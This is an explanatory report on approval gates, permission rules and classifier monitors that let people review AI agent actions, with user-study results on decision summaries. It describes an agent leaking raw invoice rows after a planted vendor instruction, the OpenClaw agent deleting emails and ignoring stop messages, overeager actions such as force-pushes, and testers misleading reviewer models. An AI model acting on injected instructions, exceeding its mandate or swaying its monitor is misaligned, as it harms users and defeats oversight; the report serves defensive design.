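# Human approval of AI agent actions from short AI-written summaries

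## How an approval request travels from agent to person and back

As a safeguard, software pauses an AI agent before it takes an action with consequences, shows a person a short description of the action, and waits for a yes or no. The description may be just the command, or a few sentences written by a language model to explain what the agent is about to do and why. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15.

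### Agents, tool calls and the action log

A language model only produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with ordinary software that acts on some of that text. To request an action, the model writes a tool call, a structured message that specifies an operation and its details, such as sending an email to a particular address with a particular attachment. The software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model as text, which the model uses to write its next call. A long task can take dozens of these rounds.

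The model always writes a call before anything happens, so the action can be held for approval. An approval gate is software outside the model that holds an action until a person, the reviewer, allows or refuses it. The place in the agent's work where the gate does this is a pause point. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard by which outside services list their tools and accept calls. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a gate on that standard by placing a small program between the agent and the tools. The program applies the user's rules to each call before passing anything on.

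The same software can keep an action log, a record of the calls and their effects. The log differs from the agent's own account of its work, which the model writes and may get wrong.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an invoice example, used throughout this report, that shows why the difference matters. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". While working, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but the email would give the auditor the raw rows the user meant to withhold. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for,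 and the final call alone shows no sign of it.

### One request, step by step

The process starts when the model writes the call to send report.csv. The call is then checked against rules, which can settle it without asking a person. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Code, a coding agent, runs these checks in a fixed order. The developer's own scripts run first and can block the call. Next come rules that forbid calls, rules that require asking for approval, the session's general mode (one mode automatically approves file edits, for instance), and finally rules that allow calls. If none of these settles the call, it goes to a function that can ask a person.

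According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks "ask" rules before "allow" rules, regardless of which is more specific. Suppose a company has one rule that requires approval for every outgoing email and a narrower rule that allows email to the auditor. Claude Code would still ask a person before emailing report.csv to the auditor. If the company had only the narrower rule, Claude Code would send the file without asking.

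When a rule requires a person's approval, the software pauses the agent's run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's toolkit for building agents. Instead of running the tool call, the software records an interruption and returns a saved copy of the agent's state, then later resumes the same run from that copy. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* notes that the saved state can be kept in a file or database while the server is off. LangChain, which makes another agent toolkit, handles approvals in much the same way. These designs don't technically require a reviewer to answer within seconds. The time pressure comes from the reviewer's other work and the number of requests.

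The reviewer then sees a decision summary, the text they will base their answer on, which can be very short. OpenAI's sample code prints one line with the agent's name, the tool's name and the raw details of the call, and asks for a yes or no. Anthropic's sample prompt has a description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a question. In the invoice case, a similar description would be "Send report.csv to the auditor", which gives a reviewer no reason to refuse. A fuller summary would include a logic chain that links the user's request to the steps so far, the pending action and its consequence. The reviewer would then read that the user asked for totals only, that the agent built this file from raw rows, and that sending it will give the auditor those rows.

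If the reviewer approves the call, the software runs it and returns the result to the model. Otherwise the call does not run, and the model receives a message saying so, perhaps with the reviewer's reason. The agent can then try again, in this case by making a new file with only the totals. Hossain and colleagues add that an approval should cover only the details the reviewer saw. If the recipient or the attachment changes afterwards, the gate has to check again.

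### Approval, veto windows and monitoring

An approval gate blocks an action until someone approves it. With a veto window, the software announces the action, waits a fixed time, perhaps a minute, and goes ahead unless someone stops it. The two can look almost identical on screen, but they lead to different results when the reviewer is away. If an agent is about to email report.csv to an auditor while the reviewer is at lunch, an approval gate holds the file and the auditor gets it late, whereas a veto window lets the email go out, and it is hard to recall.

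Monitoring is looser than either. A person or program follows what the agent does and may step in, but the agent does not wait for them. In the invoice case, someone reading the log would learn of the mistake only after the rows were gone. They could still prevent a second mistake if they had a working way to stop the agent.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, found that she could not stop an AI agent from her phone. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email and calendars, on a Mac mini. In posts on X that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said she had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting. A screenshot shows that she messaged the agent from her phone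 once a minute from 6:00 to 6:03 pm, first asking what it was doing and then ordering it to stop, while it kept issuing deletion commands. She ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes there.

Yue's explanation was compaction. A model's context window holds a limited amount of text, including the conversation and everything the tools return. When it fills up, the software condenses the older material and loses some of it, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains. The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Her post had close to 10 million views by the time Ahmed (2026) wrote about it in March in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

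When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This seems to conflict with her own explanation that the rule had dropped out of the agent's context window. But the model generated the reply after the event, so it doesn't establish whether the rule was still there when the deleting began. The agent also wrote a new "hard rule" into its memory file, requiring explicit approval before it acts. This is an improvement because the file survives compaction, but the model may still fail to follow the rule.

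Wang and colleagues say that relying on such written policies is no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. A gate does not depend on that promise. Anthropic's documentation explains that instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts, while the software around it decides what may run. If software had held every delete command for approval, compaction could still have erased Yue's instruction, but she would have seen an unexpected request before any emails were deleted. However, a gate stops only the calls that its rules recognise, and Anthropic warns that a rule based on the wording of a command does not secure everything the underlying program can do.

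### Six design choices

In their May 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues sort systems that do have a gate by six choices. The first is what the person approves, which is usually a single command or call. For example, Manus, a general-purpose agent, asks for approval of each terminal command. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of a plan before the work and of the finished code change after it. Other systems show the person an edited file with the changes marked, or a request for wider access.

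The second choice, granularity, overlaps with this one. It is how much a single approval covers, which may be one command, one tool, a plan or an entire session. If the person approves all email for the session instead of just the email with report.csv, the agent can also send whatever it attaches next.

The third choice is what triggers a request. Some systems ask before every action. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little harm, and ask only when an action would reach outside. Other triggers are based on estimated risk, lists of dangerous commands, the user's own rules, or the agent's confidence falling below a threshold. The invoice email would probably set off a sandbox trigger because it leaves the company, but a list of dangerous commands would miss it.

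The fourth problem is which answers to offer, from a plain yes or no to editing the action. The most common arrangement adds a yes that the software remembers, which is also the most common response to the fifth problem, fatigue. One request to reorganise a program's login code can bring dozens of prompts in Claude Code, according to the survey. Remembered approvals remove some of these prompts, but each one widens what the agent may do without asking, and users rarely narrow it again. Sandboxing is better at reducing prompts, with Anthropic reporting an 84% cut in Claude Code, but it depends on someone having set the sandbox's boundaries correctly. Wang and colleagues favour a gate that estimates risk and requests approval only for risky actions. They cite a research prototype that stopped every targeted attack in its tests while reducing usefulness by 2%, but found no product that had adopted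 it. Anthropic's documentation now describes a related mode in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place.

The last choice is how much to show the reviewer. A request can ask "Allow this action?" with no context, or it can include a summary that the reviewer can expand for detail. The survey found that the richest displays go with plans and file edits. Single commands, such as the request to send report.csv, make up most requests in practice but tend to get only one line of raw text.

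### Measuring the reviewer's decisions

To tell whether one of these designs beats another, researchers need a measure of how well people decide with it. Hossain and colleagues use a pair:

- The unsafe approval rate is the number of unacceptable actions the reviewer approves, divided by all the unacceptable actions put to the reviewer.
- The legitimate approval rate is the number of acceptable actions the reviewer approves, divided by all the acceptable ones.

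A good reviewer has a low unsafe approval rate and a high legitimate approval rate. Either rate is easy to perfect alone, since a reviewer can reach 0% on the first by refusing everything, which stops the agent from doing anything, or 100% on the second by approving everything, which protects nobody. A reviewer who tosses a coin scores about 50% on both, so the gap between the two rates shows how well a reviewer tells unsafe requests from legitimate ones.

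Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for separate approval rates on unsafe and legitimate requests, because it depends on how rare unsafe requests are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 requests should be refused. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but stops none of the unsafe actions. A second reviewer, who approves 30% of unsafe requests and 90% of legitimate ones, stops 7 of the 10 unsafe actions but also refuses 99 legitimate ones. The second reviewer's overall accuracy is lower, at just under 90%, and 93% of their 106 refusals are mistakes.

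Calculating either rate requires knowing which requests reviewers should have refused. Researchers running an experiment know this because they write the requests. A company studying its own reviewers usually doesn't, but it can easily count how often they approve requests.

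## Choosing which actions stop for a person

A reviewer can refuse only the actions they are asked to approve. In the invoice task, the agent opens files, searches old emails and adds up figures before it asks to send anything. Approving each of those steps could be as much work for a person as doing the job themselves, so someone has to decide beforehand which actions need approval.

An approval gate can choose which actions to stop in three ways. It can require a person's approval for every action, apply rules that the user, an employer or the agent's maker wrote in advance, or send each action to a second model, which lets most of them run and holds back the rest. Claude Code offers all three and lets users combine them.

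Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that products tend either to interrupt the user often or to let a model approve actions with little explanation and few ways to adjust it. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to switch this off or approve anything in advance. They could not set any permissions for the remote browser that the model controls in ChatGPT's agent mode.

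The 21 research systems in the same survey focus more on rules. Twelve reduce the work of writing them, for instance by accepting ordinary language or predicting the rules from the task. Twelve, including only five of the first group, enforce the rules with ordinary code instead of a model, so the answer is the same every time.

### How allow, ask and deny rules combine

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Anthropic's documentation points out that an allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a deny rule. If a company denies all outgoing email and allows email to the auditor, the agent can't email the auditor. To get that exception, the company has to leave email off the deny list, allow the auditor's address, and have the agent ask a person before emailing anyone else. This is clumsy, but mistakes mostly lead to blocked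 work or extra prompts, and nobody can weaken a ban by adding a permission.

Command lines are harder to match because an agent can chain several commands together. Claude Code splits the chain and checks each part. The chain runs without a prompt only if every part has permission. A single part that matches a deny rule blocks the whole chain, and one that matches an ask rule pauses it. In manual mode, Claude Code also asks for approval if it can't work out what the parts are or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

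Users also create rules without quite meaning to. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in that project, whereas permission to edit files lapses when the session ends. Some of these rules are very broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command starting with "python", a program that can run almost any code.

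For limits that must hold however the agent words a command, Anthropic recommends a sandbox.

### Sorting actions by consequence

People know whether they mind an agent spending their money, but most don't think in terms of the commands it runs. Approval rules can be based on effects like spending if the software can tell which actions spend money.

One test is whether anyone can undo the action. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model screens the agent's actions. By default, the agent can edit most files in the project folder without review, since a developer can usually restore the earlier version. The mode blocks the agent from permanently destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete jobs it created during the session. Another test is the action's impact. The same defaults stop the agent from changing a team's shared infrastructure or releasing software to live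 users.

Reading private data fits neither test well. It makes no change that could be reversed, but nobody can take back what the agent has read. Yan makes it one of four categories, along with spending money, sending or publishing information, and deleting something. The user sets each category to "allow", "ask" or "never". If several rules cover an action, the strictest one applies.

Applying these categories requires labelling the tools that agents call. Yan used a language model to do this from each tool's name, description and expected inputs. On 100 unfamiliar tools, many of them ambiguous or high-stakes by design, the model's labels matched those of human labellers on the main action for 90% and on the full set of actions for 69%. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. With the model's labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped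 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary stops to 7%.

In the invoice case, even perfect labels would not distinguish an email with totals attached from one with raw rows, because the software labels each tool once and does not look at each call. The email tool counts as "send" either way, so an "ask" rule would stop both emails, and the reviewer would have to tell them apart.

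### When a pause is worth its cost

Whether to stop an action depends on what the pause prevents and what it costs. Suppose that:

- q is the chance that the action is unwanted.
- h is the chance that the reviewer catches it if so.
- L is the loss if an unwanted action runs.
- c is the cost of the pause, in the reviewer's time and the agent's delay.
- r is the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action, and B is the cost of that refusal.

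Without a pause, the expected loss is qL. With a pause, c is certain. An unwanted action still gets past the reviewer with probability q(1 − h) and costs L, and the reviewer wrongly refuses a good action with probability (1 − q)r, which costs B. The total is c + q(1 − h)L + (1 − q)rB. The pause pays when this total is smaller than qL, which simplifies to:

**qhL > c + (1 − q)rB**

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the loss that asking causes. Using the approval rates from the previous section, h is one minus the unsafe approval rate, and r is one minus the legitimate approval rate.

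For example, suppose one action in 200 is unwanted (q = 0.5%) and the reviewer catches 60% of those (h = 0.6). Each pause takes 30 seconds of the reviewer's time, which costs $0.50 at $60 an hour. The reviewer also refuses 5% of good actions, and each of those refusals costs $5.

| | L = $2,000 | L = $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented, qhL | $6.00 | $0.15 |
| Price of asking, c + (1 − q)rB | $0.75 | $0.75 |
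| Better choice | Pause | Let it run |

The break-even loss is about $250. A third of the cost of asking comes from good actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake. A clearer request could reduce these refusals and make more pauses worthwhile, even if it took no less time to read.

The break-even loss is sensitive to h, the share of unwanted actions the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only one in ten, it rises to about $1,500. h also depends partly on what else the gate stops, because every extra request takes up some of the reviewer's attention. A pause that is worthwhile on its own can therefore make all the others less useful, and the formula does not include this effect.

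L is also hard to put a number on when the harm is a leaked private message or a damaged friendship. The formula can still show how large L must be to justify asking. With the numbers above, asking about an action makes sense only for someone who would pay more than $250 to avoid the harm.

For actions that people can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This veto window lowers c because nobody has to answer. It probably also lowers h, since a reviewer who is away catches nothing, so it suits actions where L is small.

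### How often to ask during a long task

The formula treats each action separately, but in a long task an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz had earlier weighed expected benefits and drawbacks to decide when software should step in, one decision at a time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), presented at the CHI conference in April 2026, extended this approach to tasks with many steps.

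They began by watching eight people use three agents for tasks such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants mostly checked only at the end. When the result looked wrong, they usually read the record from the start to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end.

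The researchers used this pattern to model the user's time. Each step has its own chance of success, and once one step fails, every later step counts as wrong. A check takes a little time. If it finds a problem, the user also has to search back to the last check, and the agent has to repeat the spoiled steps. The model works backwards from the end of the task, finding the next check that gives the lowest expected total time from each point. In a five-step example with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and all times set equal, a user who has just confirmed step 1 should check again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

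In the main experiment, 48 participants from a university supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game, in 8 to 16 steps. The agent's assumed success rate was between 87.5% and 93% per step, so it had about a one-in-three chance of finishing without a mistake. Each participant did all three kinds of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end, and also had one run without any error.

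The extra checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. Nearly all of this reduction came from tasks with early mistakes, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with mistakes in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late mistakes took 4.5% more. Each check took 38% less time than a single check at the end, because there was less to look through. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

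This is good evidence against leaving all checks to the end. It is weaker evidence about how many checks are best, because participants never tried approving every step and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks. Participants' instincts were not always reliable either. Many considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it.

The larger limitation is that the model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. The agent can rebuild report.csv, but it can't take the file back after emailing it. In the invoice task, a check just after the agent built the file would catch the raw rows early, but the agent would still need to pause again before sending the email. As future work, Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's accuracy.

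### A second model as the first reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a screening model that does most of the reviewer's work, on the grounds that users accepted 93% of prompts anyway.

Many actions run without review by the screening model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The first tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions that the user's own rules allow. Claude Code first suspends the broadest of those rules, including blanket permission for Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without review. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, falls into the third tier and goes to the classifier.

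The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage takes the same material and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
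| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% figure matters most for overreach, but it is a rough estimate. With 52 cases, a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history.

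The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's own prose because an agent that oversteps can also produce a persuasive reason for doing so, such as that the user implicitly approved the step earlier, and that reason could sway the verdict. It also left out tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. In tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

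In the invoice case, the classifier would receive the request for "summary totals only", the call that copied rows into report.csv and the call that sends the file, but not the vendor's note that caused the problem. Those inputs may well be enough to expose the mismatch. Many human reviewers get only the final call and perhaps a one-line description.

Auto mode rarely asks a person about an action it has blocked. It sends the refusal back to the agent and prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or when one of the user's own "ask" rules applies.

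A different design could send every flagged action to a reviewer. In the earlier illustrative example, 5 of 1,000 actions are unwanted. A classifier with Anthropic's error rates would flag about 4 of those and about 4 good ones, so the reviewer would get 8 requests, half of them unwanted. A pause would then be worth its cost if an unwanted action would lose more than about $2. A reviewer who caught 60% of the unwanted actions they saw would stop 2.5 on average, compared with 3 if they reviewed all 1,000 actions at the same catch rate. Screening would therefore save 992 prompts but stop slightly fewer unwanted actions. It would stop more if fatigue from reviewing all 1,000 lowered the reviewer's catch rate below 50%.

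### Later tests and OpenAI's reviewer

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026, and has since made it the default for interactive sessions on nearly all of them. The March error rates are for a classifier that ran on the model Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. The developer site Hyrax gives the counts from one comparison. Out of 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and human testers blocked 143, or 13.6%. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, la modalità auto ora è predefinita su Pro e Max* adds that Anthropic commissioned an outside company to run the test. (The article gives 1,053 as the number of people, but the percentages fit Hyrax's count of commands.)

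In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The August result is consistent with this, but it suggests that the testers were not reviewing that carefully. If reviewers at work catch as little as 13.6%, the break-even loss in the earlier example rises from $250 to about $1,100, and many pauses that seem worthwhile in theory cost more than they save.

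OpenAI released a comparable system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. It reviews only actions that need approval to go beyond the agent's sandbox or existing permissions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

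OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what the reviewing model should read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that its reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing context. It could therefore find out what report.csv contains. However, this also exposes it to the agent's justifications and any planted instructions, both of which Anthropic keeps out. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. Anthropic's classifier caught 83%, but its cases came from real sessions, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and the company says that it offers no guarantee of security.

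More text may not solve the problem, because a command's effect can depend on files that the command doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally removes temporary files. Instructions stored in the project determine what it deletes, so the same command can delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command with no network connection, and gives an approving model a short report of what changed. Caper then either keeps the result or restores the snapshot.

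Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command called a tool that destroyed a file. Each task had a matching version with a harmless tool. Without approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Auto mode reduced this to 62.7% and Caper to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. The researchers designed these tasks to expose this weakness, and they ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result is not a fair measure of Anthropic's product. The gap was smaller on a more varied set of 682 tasks from another team, where 19.7% ended in harm without approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

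A trial run helps less when an action has effects outside the machine, since nobody can roll back a sent email. Caper can hold an attempted transfer and list its destination and the files the program had read, which is the information a reviewer would need for report.csv. So far, it handles only shell commands.

### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Yan compared the three approaches directly in August 2026, with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading bank transactions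 and reading private messages.

One group of 34 people decided on every action. For a second group of 44, a model had screened the actions in advance, allowing eight and sending ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories, and the software applied their rules. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside the categories and ran automatically for this group.

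| | Decided on every action | Model screened first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided on everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with a screening model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time. The adjusted estimate was 12.9 seconds faster than deciding on everything, with an interval from 46.3 seconds faster to 20.6 seconds slower.

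The main explanation is the rules that people chose. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so participants had mostly left the decision for later. The group faced 245 instances of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

The clearest example is private data, where every action was overreach, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything the tasks required. But participants did not know in advance what would come up that day, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked to read their private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed. In other categories, "never" did block 11 actions that the tasks required.

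The approval rates of 40.3%, 46.1% and 66.8% don't come from a randomised comparison. In the first two groups, every participant got a prompt for all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants got a prompt only for the categories where they had chosen "ask". Someone firmly against an agent reading their messages would probably have chosen "never", so their refusal would not have counted towards the approval rate. The people who did get prompts may have been more willing to approve from the start.

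This selection does not seem to explain the whole gap. Even if everyone who had settled a case in advance would have refused it at a prompt, the rule-writing group would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. The difference in overreach blocked is more reliable because it counts every case for every participant. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited an extra batch only for the rule-writing group, but the result was similar without that batch. It is not known why people who wrote rules approved more.

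The group that decided on everything blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Its members made only 18 decisions, about plainly worded everyday actions, and more than a third of those actions were overreach. They also had nothing of their own at stake. The task is harder for a developer deep in a long session where nearly every prompt is harmless.

Yan concludes that permission screens should make clear what a rule settles in advance and what it leaves for the user to decide later. Yan also suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a user's repeated decisions. For example, after a user approves several messages to one person, it could offer to allow all messages to that person. This would remove many prompts, but it would also let the agent send report.csv to the auditor without asking anyone, because the rule checks only the recipient, and the recipient wasn't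 the problem in that case.

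## What the decision summary tells the reviewer

When an approval gate stops an action, the reviewer may know only what is on the screen. In Yan's study, participants could judge most requests from the wording alone. For example, a $25 lounge pass is plainly an extra purchase. The email with report.csv is harder to judge because every detail of the request is acceptable. A reviewer can catch the problem only if the decision summary includes facts from earlier in the task.

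### What each layer can reveal

A summary can contain up to six layers of information:

| Layer | In the invoice case | What a reviewer can detect with it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | "Send report.csv to the auditor" | An action that nobody asked for | A wrong detail, such as a similar address |
| Exact command and arguments | The email tool, full address and attachment | A wrong recipient, file or amount | What the file contains, or what a script will do |
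| User's original restriction | "Summary totals only" | A request that openly breaks the restriction | Whether the attachment complies with it |
| Relevant earlier steps | The agent selected raw rows, then wrote report.csv | Where the file came from | The link to the restriction, unless the reviewer works it out |
| Consequence | The auditor will receive raw rows | A conflict with the restriction | Whether the statement is true |
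| Evidence | Links to the entries in the action log | A false or unsupported statement | Anything the log did not record |

Most approval requests show only a description or the exact command. In the Cursor coding tool's forum thread *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user asked for a button that would explain an unfamiliar command before approval. Someone who appeared to be on Cursor's staff replied that the approval card shows why the software paused but not what the command does, and suggested pasting the command into a separate chat.

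The effect of an exact command can be hard to judge, whether the command is long or short. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to the misuse in 31 of them. People chose which cases to report, so the figures don't show how often this happens. In an example from OpenAI's Codex, the prompt showed a chain of shell commands that only replaced one word in one file. "python3 setup.py" looks simpler, but its effect depends on what is in setup.py, as with "make clean" in the previous section.

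An "Explain" button would help with both of those commands. It would not help with report.csv, where the problem lies outside the command.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* calls it a common mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, and recommends adding the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. It also warns against making reviewers search through raw logs. It suggests storing the full record and highlighting the main factors, but choosing which factors to highlight is difficult.

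### The same request written four ways

The invoice request shows how much that choice matters. A bare prompt might be:

> Send report.csv to the auditor. Allow?

Showing the exact call adds the details that the software will use:

> Tool: send email
>
> To: external auditor (approved recipient)
>
> Attachment: report.csv
>
> Allow?

This would expose a changed address or a second attachment. Here all the details are correct, so the extra precision could even be reassuring. A chronological log adds the user's instruction and the history:

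> Your instruction: reconcile the supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only".
>
> 1. Opened the supplier invoices.
> 2. Read a note from a vendor.
> 3. Selected the raw invoice rows.
> 4. Wrote report.csv.
> 5. Ready to email report.csv to the auditor.
>
> Allow?

The answer is in the log, but the reviewer has to realise that the rows from step 3 went into the file from step 4. In a long task, those two lines could be far apart. A logic chain makes the connection for them:

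The decision summary gives the reviewer the original instruction, the relevant steps the agent has taken, and the effect of the next action. For example, it might read: "You asked the agent to send the auditor 'summary totals only', but it copied raw invoice rows into report.csv (steps 3 and 4). The next action would email that file, including the raw rows, to the auditor. Do you want to allow this?"

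Only the logic chain directly states that the agent built the file from raw rows. It has fewer than 40 words and leaves the reviewer to decide whether the email breaks the restriction.

### How 80 reviewers did

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces that closely match these versions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. After two practice requests, each participant approved or refused 12 more, half of them malicious, for 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

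Some malicious requests were local violations, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the call itself. Twice as many were cumulative violations, such as the invoice email, which a reviewer can recognise only by knowing the earlier steps.

The researchers' own interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's restriction at the top and shows the exact pending call beside the history of the files involved. A statement of the consequence appears directly above the buttons, with the supporting log entries highlighted. The ledger contains the same facts as the chronological log and never labels a request as a violation, so any difference between the two should come from how the ledger organises the facts.

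| | Conventional prompt | Exact call | Chronological log | Ledger with consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Gap between the rates (points) | 36.7 | 46.7 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
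| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger.

That last improvement is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, among other things, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, which includes zero. Legitimate approvals were an estimated 1.7 points lower with the ledger, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Comprehension was an estimated 5.1 points higher, but this interval also included zero. The evidence on speed was a little stronger, with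 decisions about 5.4 seconds faster and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds faster.

Even with the ledger, participants approved nearly a quarter of the malicious requests, although the restriction and the consequence that conflicted with it were on the same screen.

The ledger seemed to help most in 12-step tasks, where participants approved 13 of 60 malicious requests, compared with 20 of 60 with the log. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for these cases, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. However, the ledger's 23% approval rate on these requests was about the same as its overall rate. Participants using the log did better than usual on them, which could easily be chance with so few decisions.

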